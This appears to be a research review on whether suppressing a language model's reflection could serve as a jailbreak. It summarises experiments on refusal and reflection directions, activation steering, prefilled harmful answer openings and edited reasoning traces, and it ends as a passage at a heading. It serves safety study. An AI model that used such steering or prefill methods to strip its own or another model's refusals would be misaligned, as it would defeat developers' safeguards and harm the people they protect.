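# Suppressing a language model's self-critique as a jailbreak route: the evidence and the defences

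## Refusal, self-critique and the claim that one depends on the other

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons. While answering, many models reread the request, check a step of their reasoning or revise a draft, which researchers call reflection or self-critique. Rereading a request may help a model detect that it is harmful, so an attacker who could switch reflection off might get answers that the model normally withholds. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) raised this risk but did not test it on refusals.

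### How a model writes and where a refusal can begin

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the whole text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually from among the most likely. After "The capital of France is", for example, the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.95. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. In a chat, the text also includes the user's message and hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The model can't remove a token in this process, so it can correct what it wrote earlier only by adding more text, and every earlier token changes the probabilities of those that follow.

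An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, but a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. In the trace, it breaks the problem into steps, tries approaches and sometimes abandons them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this extra writing with large gains in mathematics, coding and science.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model's first words are already either an apology or the start of an answer, so whether it refuses must be determined at the boundary between the prompt and the response. In a reasoning model, by contrast, this could be determined before the trace starts, anywhere inside it, or in the transition from the trace to the final answer. The rule for chat models has exceptions. Using *XSTest*, their test for needless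 refusals, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) recorded responses that opened with a refusal and then answered the question anyway.

### How models learn to refuse

The first and longest stage of training, pre-training, exposes a language model to billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model that is good at continuing text. The model learns to refuse mostly in later training. Röttger and colleagues mention that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and that OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

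That later training, called post-training, uses a few standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a score rewards the good ones; when the score comes from people's ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In adversarial training, developers collect attacks that have worked and train the model to withstand them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers still consistently find new attacks that work.

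OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company for years trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent they could infer from the prompt. The paper shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts given to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material, but the wording of one sounds slightly more sinister. The model refused that one and answered the other in full.

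For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from the request to the answer. The reward during reinforcement learning is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* rates helpfulness from 0 to 1 and *s* rates safety from 0 (a severe breach of the safety policy) to 1 (full compliance). A dangerous answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, while a polite refusal that offers safe alternatives can still score well.

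Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer. The reinforcement stage therefore rewards the final answer regardless of whether the model reflected before giving it. The supervised stage before it does encourage reflection, because its examples include reasoning traces that refer to the written policy before answering. A model trained this way has at least been trained on examples of safety reflection, meaning reflection on whether a request or an answer would cause harm, but this does not show that its refusals depend on it.

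### Jailbreaks and how to count them

A jailbreak here means any input or intervention that makes a model give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to prompts that get around a system's safeguards. The wider definition is more useful here because much of the evidence on reflection comes from experiments that intervene on the model's internals.

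The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. This number can mislead on its own, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score of 0%. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Evaluations therefore also need the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. This rate is 100% for a model that refuses everything and 0% for a model that answers everything, whose attack success rate is 100%.

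Real models fall between these extremes, and lowering one rate tends to raise the other. *XSTest* contains 250 safe prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous (such as a question about how to kill a computer process), and 200 unsafe ones. In 2023 one version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, while a Mistral model refused almost none of them but complied with even the most unsafe requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found the same trade-off in newer models. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 refused only 3.9% and 5.4% of safe prompts, and models with such low rates also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones. A defence may therefore lower the attack success rate simply by making the model refuse more prompts of every kind.

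Compliance also has to be defined carefully. A program that searches for stock apologies will count rambling nonsense as a successful attack because it contains none. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead used a score between 0 and 1 that combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its response was. Safe-completion training makes a yes-or-no count harder, because an answer that stays general and leaves out the dangerous details is neither a plain refusal nor a successful attack.

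### Three activities called reflection

"Reflection" can refer to three things that are easy to confuse. A model may check its own reasoning, for example by rereading a calculation and finding a mistake. It may check reasoning that someone else supplied, such as a worked solution in the user's message. It may also judge whether a request or a draft answer would cause harm.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, separates self-reflection, in which a model considers its own reasoning, from situational reflection, in which it examines reasoning from another source. The distinction matters because models do not do equally well at both, and Chang and colleagues studied only situational reflection.

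The best evidence comes from Tsui (2025), whose *Self-Correction Bench* shows models the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same false statement begins the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. Only the marker for whose turn it is differs. If the model corrects the mistake only in the first condition, its failure in the second cannot be due to a lack of arithmetic ability.

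Tsui calculates the gap, called the blind spot, by dividing how often the model reaches the right answer when the error is its own by how often it does so when the error is the user's, then subtracting the result from 1. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 user errors but only 28 of 100 of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average over 14 open chat models without reasoning traces was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct their own errors but usually didn't.

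Tsui traces the gap to training data. The typical example in ordinary chat datasets contained no words of self-correction, while two datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap in reasoning models. The planted errors are also somewhat artificial. When Tsui took errors that models had made unprompted and presented them back as someone else's, the models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, and nobody can tell whether they overlooked the rest or lacked the knowledge to recognise them. A later paper, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), notes that the training methods that improve self-correction do not formally explain why writing a token should make its error harder to detect.

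Judging harm is even less like catching an arithmetic slip, which is wrong under any policy. Whether to explain how a pathogen spreads depends on the developer's rules and on who is asking. Harm-checking also applies both to someone else's text, the request, and to the model's own half-written answer. Models may spot harm more readily in the request than in their own draft, but this is a guess by analogy with Tsui's result, which comes from tests of mathematics, logic, object tracking and factual errors. Evidence that an intervention stops a model from catching bad arithmetic therefore may not apply to its refusals.

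### Activations, directions and probes

Some of the evidence comes from inside the model. A model computes each token in a series of stages called layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token in the text, which is called an activation.

If a model's activations consisted of only two numbers, a researcher might find that they average (4, 3) for requests the model refuses and (1, 2) for requests it answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 1). Moving an activation in that direction makes it more like the activations of refused requests.

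A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a coming refusal, from an activation. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. With the direction (3, 1), the refused average (4, 3) scores 3×4 + 1×3 = 15 and the answered average (1, 2) scores 3×1 + 1×2 = 5, so 10 is a natural cut-off. A new request with activation (2, 2) scores 8, so the probe predicts an answer. Activation steering changes the activation instead of reading it. Adding the direction to (2, 2) gives (5, 3), which scores 18, well above the cut-off, and subtracting it gives (−1, 1), which scores −2.

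A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering is a better test of use because it involves changing the activations and checking how the behaviour changes. However, a direction can track more than its label suggests. If most of the refused requests in the batch had been about weapons, the direction (3, 1) would partly represent weapons.

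Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction from a model's activations made 13 open chat models comply with harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They found the direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. The models wrote no reasoning trace, so the result doesn't show whether reflection played any part in those refusals.

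Self-correction has not been reduced to a single direction as neatly as refusal has. Tsui extracted a direction that encodes whether an error was in the user's turn or the model's, and steering along it made models correct their own errors. The word "Wait" also produced corrections, but through a nearly independent pathway, so even ordinary mistakes seem to be corrected through more than one mechanism.

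### The claim as four conditions

For the suppression of reflection to work as a jailbreak, four things have to be true together:

1. The model evaluates the harm of a request or answer as it generates text.
2. Its refusal depends on that evaluation.
3. Someone outside the model can suppress the evaluation.
4. The model can still give useful answers once the evaluation is gone.

The claim that refusal depends on self-critique could fail in several ways. The outcome may already be fixed when the model finishes processing the prompt, leaving no later evaluation for an attacker to interrupt. Something else may settle the outcome, with the written evaluation only a by-product of it. A model may also write that a request is harmful and then comply. The difference between how often a model notes harm and how often it refuses is called the awareness-compliance gap, and where it is wide, refusals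 depend on more than recognising harm. Cutting a model's reasoning short could even increase refusals, if the model sometimes reasons its way into complying.

An attacker has to suppress reflection selectively. Reflecting on ordinary errors helps a model answer correctly, so suppressing all reflection may produce a model that complies but gives worse help. Selective suppression is possible only if safety reflection can be separated from other reflection, which is an empirical question.

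Researchers call the loss of usefulness after an attack the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured it by disguising harmless tasks as harmful ones and comparing scores before and after the attack. The best attacks lowered scores little or not at all, while others lowered them much more. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an average loss on harmless biology questions of 33.1% for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for its much stronger Opus 4.6. Neither paper measures the effect of suppressing reflection in particular, but their results suggest that defenders can't count on a jailbreak making a model much less useful.

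### Who could intervene

The danger of a working method would depend on who could use it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three levels of access matter for attacks on reflection.

Most people can only write prompts, through an app or a programming interface. They can influence a model's reflection by what they ask and how they ask it, but they cannot see its activations.

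Some users can also write the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic's API documentation calls this prefill. It has harmless uses, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format, but it also lets the user choose the opening words, where a chat model's refusal would normally begin. Providers can disable prefill, and Anthropic's API returns an error for models that don't support it. Tsui tested mostly open models because of this restriction.

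Anyone who holds a model's weights has the most access to it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, and a thief could in principle obtain those of a closed model. Someone with the weights can read and steer the model's activations, insert any text as if the model had written it, including a reasoning trace, and retrain the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fine-tuning for harmful uses and undoing earlier safety training among the known ways to strip safeguards from open-weight models. Some developers of closed models also sell limited retraining, so a customer can sometimes alter a model without holding its weights.

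Suppressing reflection may therefore add little to what someone who has the weights can already do. The report defines "marginal risk" as the extent to which something increases risk beyond what existing models and technologies already pose. By that standard, a steering experiment on an open-weight model can teach us much about how refusals work but is weak evidence of added danger, unless a prompt or a prefilled answer can produce the same effect.

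## Reflection as a direction in a model's activations

The evidence that a model can still produce useful text with its reflection switched off comes from mathematics, science and logic questions, where checking the answers shows how much accuracy the intervention lost. Chang and colleagues looked for reflection in the activations of two small models, using arithmetic problems that already contained a mistake.

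### Planted errors and three kinds of cue

The problems come from a dataset that Essential AI built for *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*. The company took GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with worked solutions, and had a language model insert small errors so that each solution ended in a wrong answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns $18 a day, but the supplied solution stops after counting the nine eggs left to sell and gives $9.

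Chang and colleagues added a short cue after the flawed solution and let the model continue. Three cues, including "Wait" and "Check", prompt the model to look again. Three others, including the symbols # and %, are neutral, and the last three, including "Answer" and "Result", prompt it to answer immediately. The researchers measured how often the model's response contained the right number.

| Kind of cue | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
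|---|---|---|
| Prompts a check | 0.397 | 0.586 |
| Neutral | 0.295 | 0.335 |
| Demands an answer | 0.051 | 0.147 |

(The three checking cues for Gemma3-4B actually average 0.603, so the printed 0.586 looks like a slip. The order of the rows doesn't change.)

The table uses accuracy as a proxy for reflection, because nobody checked whether the responses contained any self-critique. The sample responses show that accuracy and reflection can differ. After "Wait", Qwen2.5-3B continued the egg problem with "2 seconds for the answer", as if it had been told to pause. After the neutral symbols, it went straight to the wrong answer, 9, much as it did after the cue to give an answer.

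### Extracting the direction and steering with it

To find the direction, Chang and colleagues recorded the model's activation at the cue, averaged it over many problems and over the three cues of each kind, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = *μ*(check) − *μ*(answer)

The direction *v* is a difference of means, *μ*(check) − *μ*(answer), where *μ*(check) is the average activation at cues that prompt a check and *μ*(answer) is the average at cues that demand an answer. Adding *v* to the model's activations should increase reflection, and subtracting *v* should reduce it.

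Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers, the first measuring doubt about the solution and the second how much the model was about to write. If the average activation was (5, 6) after a checking cue and (2, 1) after a demand for an answer, the direction would be the difference, (3, 5). Subtracting it from an activation of (6, 6), recorded after "Wait", gives (3, 1), which is close to the activations after "Answer". Adding it to a neutral activation of (3, 4) gives (6, 9), which is further along the direction than the average activation after a checking cue.

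The researchers made this change once per problem, at the cue, on problems they had not used to compute the direction. They also tried it on a second task, predicting the output of short Python functions. Steering towards reflection generally raised accuracy and steering away lowered it, so the direction does affect behaviour. But steering towards reflection helped less than writing a checking cue, and the falls in accuracy were larger than the rises. Chang and colleagues concluded that suppressing reflection is easier than inducing it.

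### Why suppression looked easier

Their explanation is that suppression only requires the model to stop reasoning and output what it has, while enhancement requires it to recheck its steps, find the inconsistency and revise it. They compare suppression to turning up a "stop" signal.

A simpler explanation is that a model made to answer immediately has no chance to correct the supplied solution. That solution ends in a wrong number, and the easiest continuation is to copy it, as Qwen2.5-3B did in the egg problem when it answered 9 after each of the three demands. If so, the direction partly separates writing more from stopping, as in the toy example, where the length component (5) is larger than the doubt component (3). Subtracting that direction would then lower accuracy even if the model could still detect errors.

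Some of Chang and colleagues' other results favour the simpler account. They used the direction to search the models' vocabularies for new cues that shifted the activations in a similar way. On Qwen2.5-3B, one of these cues, "Then", gave an accuracy of 0.4615, well above the 0.360 for "Wait". On Gemma3-4B, "Furthermore", a word from their comparison search, did as well as "Wait" (0.588 against 0.587). Neither word expresses doubt about the solution, but both push the model to write another step. However, the best cue on Gemma3-4B was "Oops" (0.703), which does express doubt.

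Recognising an error improves accuracy beyond the benefit of having room to keep writing. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* compared three conditions that all let the model continue: no cue, "Wait", and "Wait" followed by an admission of a mistake. Accuracy was lowest with no cue and highest with the admission. When a model explicitly recognised an error after "Wait" alone, it was about as accurate as with the admission. Otherwise, it was about as accurate as with no cue. The lack of room to write probably explains most of the collapse when a cue demands an answer, but not the gain from a cue that prompts a check.

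The starting point matters too. After a neutral cue, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy is 0.244 higher than after a demand for an answer and only 0.102 lower than after a checking cue, so it has more room to fall than to rise. For Gemma3-4B the differences are 0.188 and 0.251, so the starting point can't explain the asymmetry in both models. Tsui found nearly the opposite pattern when steering two chat models that rarely corrected their own errors. Steering towards correction steadily raised the correction rate, while steering away generally kept it at or below a baseline that was often already low.

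### Suppressing reflection in a model's own reasoning

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how language models reflect on their own reasoning. A pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reflected in only 0.6% of its solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces reflected in almost all of them. The researchers cut off this version's traces just before the word "wait" and had the pretrained model continue them, which it did with reflection in 18.6% of cases. The model could evidently produce reflection before it was trained to reason, though some of the rise may be imitation, since pretrained models are good at continuing a text in the same style.

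Zhu and colleagues extracted their direction more carefully than Chang and colleagues did. Chang and colleagues compared activations for different cue words, so their direction may include differences between the words "Wait" and "Answer". Zhu and colleagues compared activations at the token just before "wait" with activations at the same kind of token, often a full stop, where no reflection followed within the next 100 tokens. A direction they extracted from science questions also worked on mathematics.

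Suppressing reflection along this direction cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on MATH-500 from 3,585 to 2,439 tokens, a saving of about 32%. Accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 91.2%. Across two model sizes and three sets of questions, the savings ranged from 11% to 32% and the losses from 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. (Zhu and colleagues also write that suppression often shortened responses by more than 50%, but their results table contains no such case.)

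Enhancing reflection also had large effects. It raised the accuracy of the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8%. In the DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, it raised accuracy by less than one point but made responses two and a half times as long. The researchers tuned the strength of each intervention separately, so these figures can't show whether suppression is easier than enhancement.

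In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) steered three reasoning models towards and away from reflection by the same amount, which allows a fairer comparison. Their reflection direction also comes from the models' own traces, and they applied it only where a new reasoning step began. The table gives the changes on MATH-500, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Tokens, suppressed | Accuracy, suppressed | Tokens, enhanced | Accuracy, enhanced |
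|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −21.9% | −1.52 | +50.4% | +0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −23.5% | −1.26 | +74.6% | +0.42 |
| QwQ-32B | −14.1% | −0.48 | +32.8% | +0.02 |

In all three models, suppressing reflection affects accuracy more than enhancing it does, but enhancing it has the larger effect on the length of the reasoning. The asymmetry that Chang and colleagues reported therefore depends on what the researcher measures and on how much the model was reflecting to begin with, and is not a general fact about reflection.

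### Why the costs differ

Failing to reflect greatly reduced accuracy on Chang and colleagues' problems but barely reduced it on Zhu and colleagues'. The main reason is that all of Chang and colleagues' solutions contained a mistake. Suppose a model catches half of the errors it meets. Without the ability to check, it would get 50 fewer answers right if all of 100 solutions contained an error, but only five fewer if 10 did. The DeepSeek-R1 model already solved 92.7% of its problems, so much of its checking could only confirm correct answers.

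The interventions also differed in how much reasoning they left. Demanding an answer leaves none, while Zhu and colleagues' shortened responses still averaged more than 2,400 tokens, enough to work through a problem and still do some checks.

Other work confirms that much reflection is redundant. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, made a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait" and "however". Its accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed, and it used about 1,000 fewer tokens per response. Part of the saving came from breaking loops of these words. Inserting one "wait" into responses that had contained none made further ones about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that some reflections merely reaffirm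 earlier content, and that suppressing them shortens responses without hurting performance.

Ding and colleagues found twice as many reflection words in wrong responses as in right ones, and Yan and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the share of reflective steps rises. These correlations don't show that reflection is useless or harmful because, as Yan and colleagues point out, hard questions both prompt more reflection and produce more wrong answers. Their steering experiments avoid this problem by changing the amount of reflection on the same questions. At the strongest suppression they report, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.84 points on MATH-500 and QwQ-32B lost only 0.34, so the stronger model could do without more of its reflection.

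### What the direction represents

A direction that changes how much a model reflects may also carry other information. Yan and colleagues suspected that uncertainty triggers reflection, and trained a probe to predict from the reflection direction whether a model's final answer was correct. They scored the probe on how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.850 on the 14-billion-parameter model, against 0.716 for a probe on the model's final layer, but only 0.564 on QwQ-32B, barely better than chance. In a separate test on the 8-billion-parameter model, the next token was harder to predict in steps just before a reflection. These results suggest that uncertainty is one trigger of reflection among others.

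A model can refuse a request without being uncertain about it. For example, it may immediately recognise that a request for a weapon is harmful. If the reflection direction mostly tracks doubt about a calculation, subtracting it could leave that recognition untouched.

The direction may also include part of the model's general reasoning. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, found that a raw difference of means overlaps substantially with the average activation across all reasoning, reflective or not. They filtered out noise and then removed the overlap. If the raw direction in the toy example were (3, 5) and the shared reasoning direction (0, 1), removing the overlap would leave (3, 0), which tracks only doubt. With the cleaned direction, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 21.8% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost 0.1 points of accuracy. On the 350 problems not used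 to build the direction, it used 23.4% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

Hu and colleagues say that this removes one measured source of overlap but doesn't fully separate reflection from reasoning. They also found that small changes tend to grow as they pass through the model, which was true of 43 of the 44 layers they tested. An intervention aimed at reflection can therefore change much else. If such an intervention made the model refuse less often, that alone would not show that its refusals had depended on reflection.

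### Recovery from altered reasoning traces

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but editing the text of its reasoning trace can also disturb reflection. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models this way. They took traces that had led to correct answers in mathematics, science and logic, altered each at one of five points, and had the same model continue from there eight times. Some alterations were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others inserted random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, a wrong step or a false mathematical fact.

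The models nearly always recovered, meaning at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model recovered least well, and early alterations did more damage than late ones. Even after five wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models kept more than 99% of their accuracy. Reasoning models that have learned to correct themselves are thus hard to derail with a planted mistake. This agrees with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have a small, sometimes negative, blind spot for their own errors.

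Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. A language model marked which of the 20 sentences after each alteration questioned the preceding reasoning. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share jumped after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences.

One alteration, paraphrasing, lowered the share of doubtful sentences. When another model reworded the whole trace so far while keeping its content, the share fell to 6.8% in the paraphrased text and stayed low, at 7.6%, in what the reasoning model wrote next. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although accuracy remained high. It shortened traces by 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models but more than tripled their length in the other two.

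von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery and that a confident style suppresses it. The second half of that conclusion is well supported, because the models kept to the confident style after the paraphrase ended. The link from lost doubt to lost accuracy is weaker, since a paraphrase changes more than the expressions of doubt. When the researchers added "Wait" after paraphrased traces on the logic problems, the share of problems on which models recovered rose by 3.0 percentage points for the earliest alterations and by only 0.2 for the latest.

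*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* found that models identified most unhelpful thoughts when asked about them but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own traces. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Von Recum and colleagues may have found better recovery partly because they used only problems that every model had already solved and kept most of each model's own sound reasoning in place. The unhelpful-thoughts paper also includes a jailbreak experiment, in which the smallest models were the least distracted by inserted thoughts meant to trigger harmful responses. That experiment edited text and did not measure a reflection direction, but it shows that good recovery in mathematics doesn't guarantee good recovery on harmful requests.

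### From arithmetic to refusals

Chang and colleagues did not measure refusals. They inferred the jailbreak risk from their finding that reflection is easy to suppress and the observation that many jailbreaks press a model to respond immediately. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but such jailbreaks may work for other reasons, for instance because they replace the opening words in which a chat model would normally refuse. Chang and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and they say the results may not hold for larger ones.

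Their restriction to reasoning that someone else supplied matters less when a model checks a request, which someone else also wrote, than when it checks its own trace or draft answer. The directions that Zhu's and Yan's groups extracted are better candidates for checks on the model's own text. None of these experiments separated checking for harm from checking for mistakes.

Suppressing reflection reduces performance on ordinary mathematics only slightly because most of the checks it removes would have found no error. A harmful request is more like one of the errors Chang and colleagues planted, since there is always something for a check to find. The small losses in Zhu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that suppression would leave refusals intact. They do suggest that if suppression reduced refusals, the model would often still be capable enough to give useful answers.

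No published study appears to have suppressed a reflection direction on harmful requests and measured how often the model refused. Tsui says an attacker could use steering to suppress self-correction, but notes that this requires access to the model's weights and that stronger attacks already exist.

Among the most closely related experiments, *Self-Guard* (2026) steers models towards safety reflection, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steers refusal itself. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) used a prompt to make models reflect on safety after various kinds of retraining or editing had stripped their safeguards. The average harmfulness score fell from 5.00 to 1.00 in a Qwen model retrained by reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in one retrained on example responses. The paper attributes the difference to how much awareness of harm each method leaves in the model. The Llama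 results don't fit this explanation well, as scores fell from 5.00 to 2.70 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after training on examples. Adding reflection can evidently restore caution in some models, but these experiments don't test whether removing it from an ordinary model reduces caution.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering learned entirely from harmless data, for purposes such as following instructions better, also weakened refusals. The paper attributes this partly to the first few words of the response becoming more likely to be cooperative, and partly to a shift that made the model's internal representations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones. Suppressing reflection could weaken refusals in the same incidental way, so experiments that test its effect need a careful control.

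A proper test would compare the reflection direction with a random direction of the same size, as Tsui did for arithmetic, and with directions for unrelated behaviours. It would measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and answer quality. It would also have to intervene in the model before its refusal was determined.

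## When a reasoning model decides to refuse

Suppressing reflection can change whether a model refuses only if the model reflects before that outcome is fixed. An ordinary chat model has little opportunity to do so, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Experiments on open models show which parts of that text affect whether the model refuses.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

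In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the chat and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities each version assigned to the next token at each point in the answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

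The base Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with their most effective refusal phrase. When they instead started the chat models' answers with the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward rarely penalises what would follow one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a different, staged training method that made unsafe text less likely throughout the response. Its measure of suppression averaged 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, compared with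 3.3 for the standard method.

### Does the outcome depend on the trace?

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether four open reasoning models settle on a refusal before their reasoning trace begins. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different traces. If the refusal were already settled, it wouldn't depend on which trace the model wrote. Two DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-8B had learned to reason by distillation, which means imitating text from a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning instead, including training to reason about a written safety policy.

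The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five test sets. For this experiment they added 500 more borderline prompts because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt. Each answer received a score from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

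They then compared the standard deviation of the scores with and without the trace held fixed. In their example, a prompt has two traces. Every answer that follows the first trace scores 0 and every answer that follows the second scores 1, so the standard deviation within each trace is 0. Across the whole prompt, the average is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The trace therefore determines the score, which can't be predicted from the prompt alone. If each trace had instead led to an even mix of 0s and 1s, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 in both cases, and knowing the trace would not have helped predict the score.

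| Model | Average score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models, cut it by 38% in Qwen3-8B and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B.

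Part of this fall is arithmetic. Suppose one of a prompt's 25 answers scores 1 and the others score 0. The spread over all 25 is 0.196. The trace that produced the 1 has a spread of 0.4 and the other four traces have a spread of 0, so the average within traces is 0.08. The spread has fallen by more than half, although a single differing answer is almost no evidence of whether the trace mattered.

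The better evidence comes from prompts where different traces led to different outcomes, but answers following the same trace almost always agreed. If every answer were an independent coin flip, the answers would be unanimous within each of the five traces for only about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts close to this pattern in each of the two models they examined further. On those prompts, the outcome depends on the trace. *Beyond a Single Direction* supports this with steering experiments in which refusal depended on both the model's activations and its trace.

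A small spread across a prompt's traces doesn't show that the model decided before it started reasoning. It might decide during the trace and reach the same decision every time.

### The opening of the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues used 32 of these prompts for each of the two models to find the point in the trace where the outcome is settled. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. From each cut, they had the model write the rest of the trace and an answer ten times. Once all ten answers agree, the sentences kept so far have determined the outcome.

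In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the spread dropped sharply within the first few sentences, and for many prompts within the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole trace.

To test the effect of the first sentence alone, the researchers took five opening sentences that the Llama-based model had written in response to one harmful request and sampled 15 completions from each. The openings were close in meaning, yet their average scores were 0.00, 0.07, 0.18, 0.87 and 0.98. With the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, the same openings scored 0.13, 0.15, 0.58, 1.00 and 1.00, in the same order. Both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have inherited the same associations between openings and outcomes. The researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

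Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a related weakness by comparing distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They measured how strongly each model's activations pointed towards refusal. This refusal signal was fairly similar in a distilled model and its chat counterpart while they read a harmful prompt, but at the first token of the response it dropped in the distilled model and stayed strong in the chat model. The gap widened greatly in two of the three pairs and only slightly in the third.

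The researchers then forced the trace to begin with a word or short phrase about safety. Depending on the wording, the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to between 3.5% and 10.5% for the Llama-based model, and from 49.2% to between 15.7% and 27.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at the first token had a similar effect, so the start of the trace influences what these models do.

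Distillation may explain why the opening matters so much in the DeepSeek models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate reasoning traces can learn to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilled models are less safe with reasoning on than off, which would fit this explanation. But the Llama-based model and GPT-OSS-20B also differ in size, so comparing them can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

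### Predicting refusal from the first token

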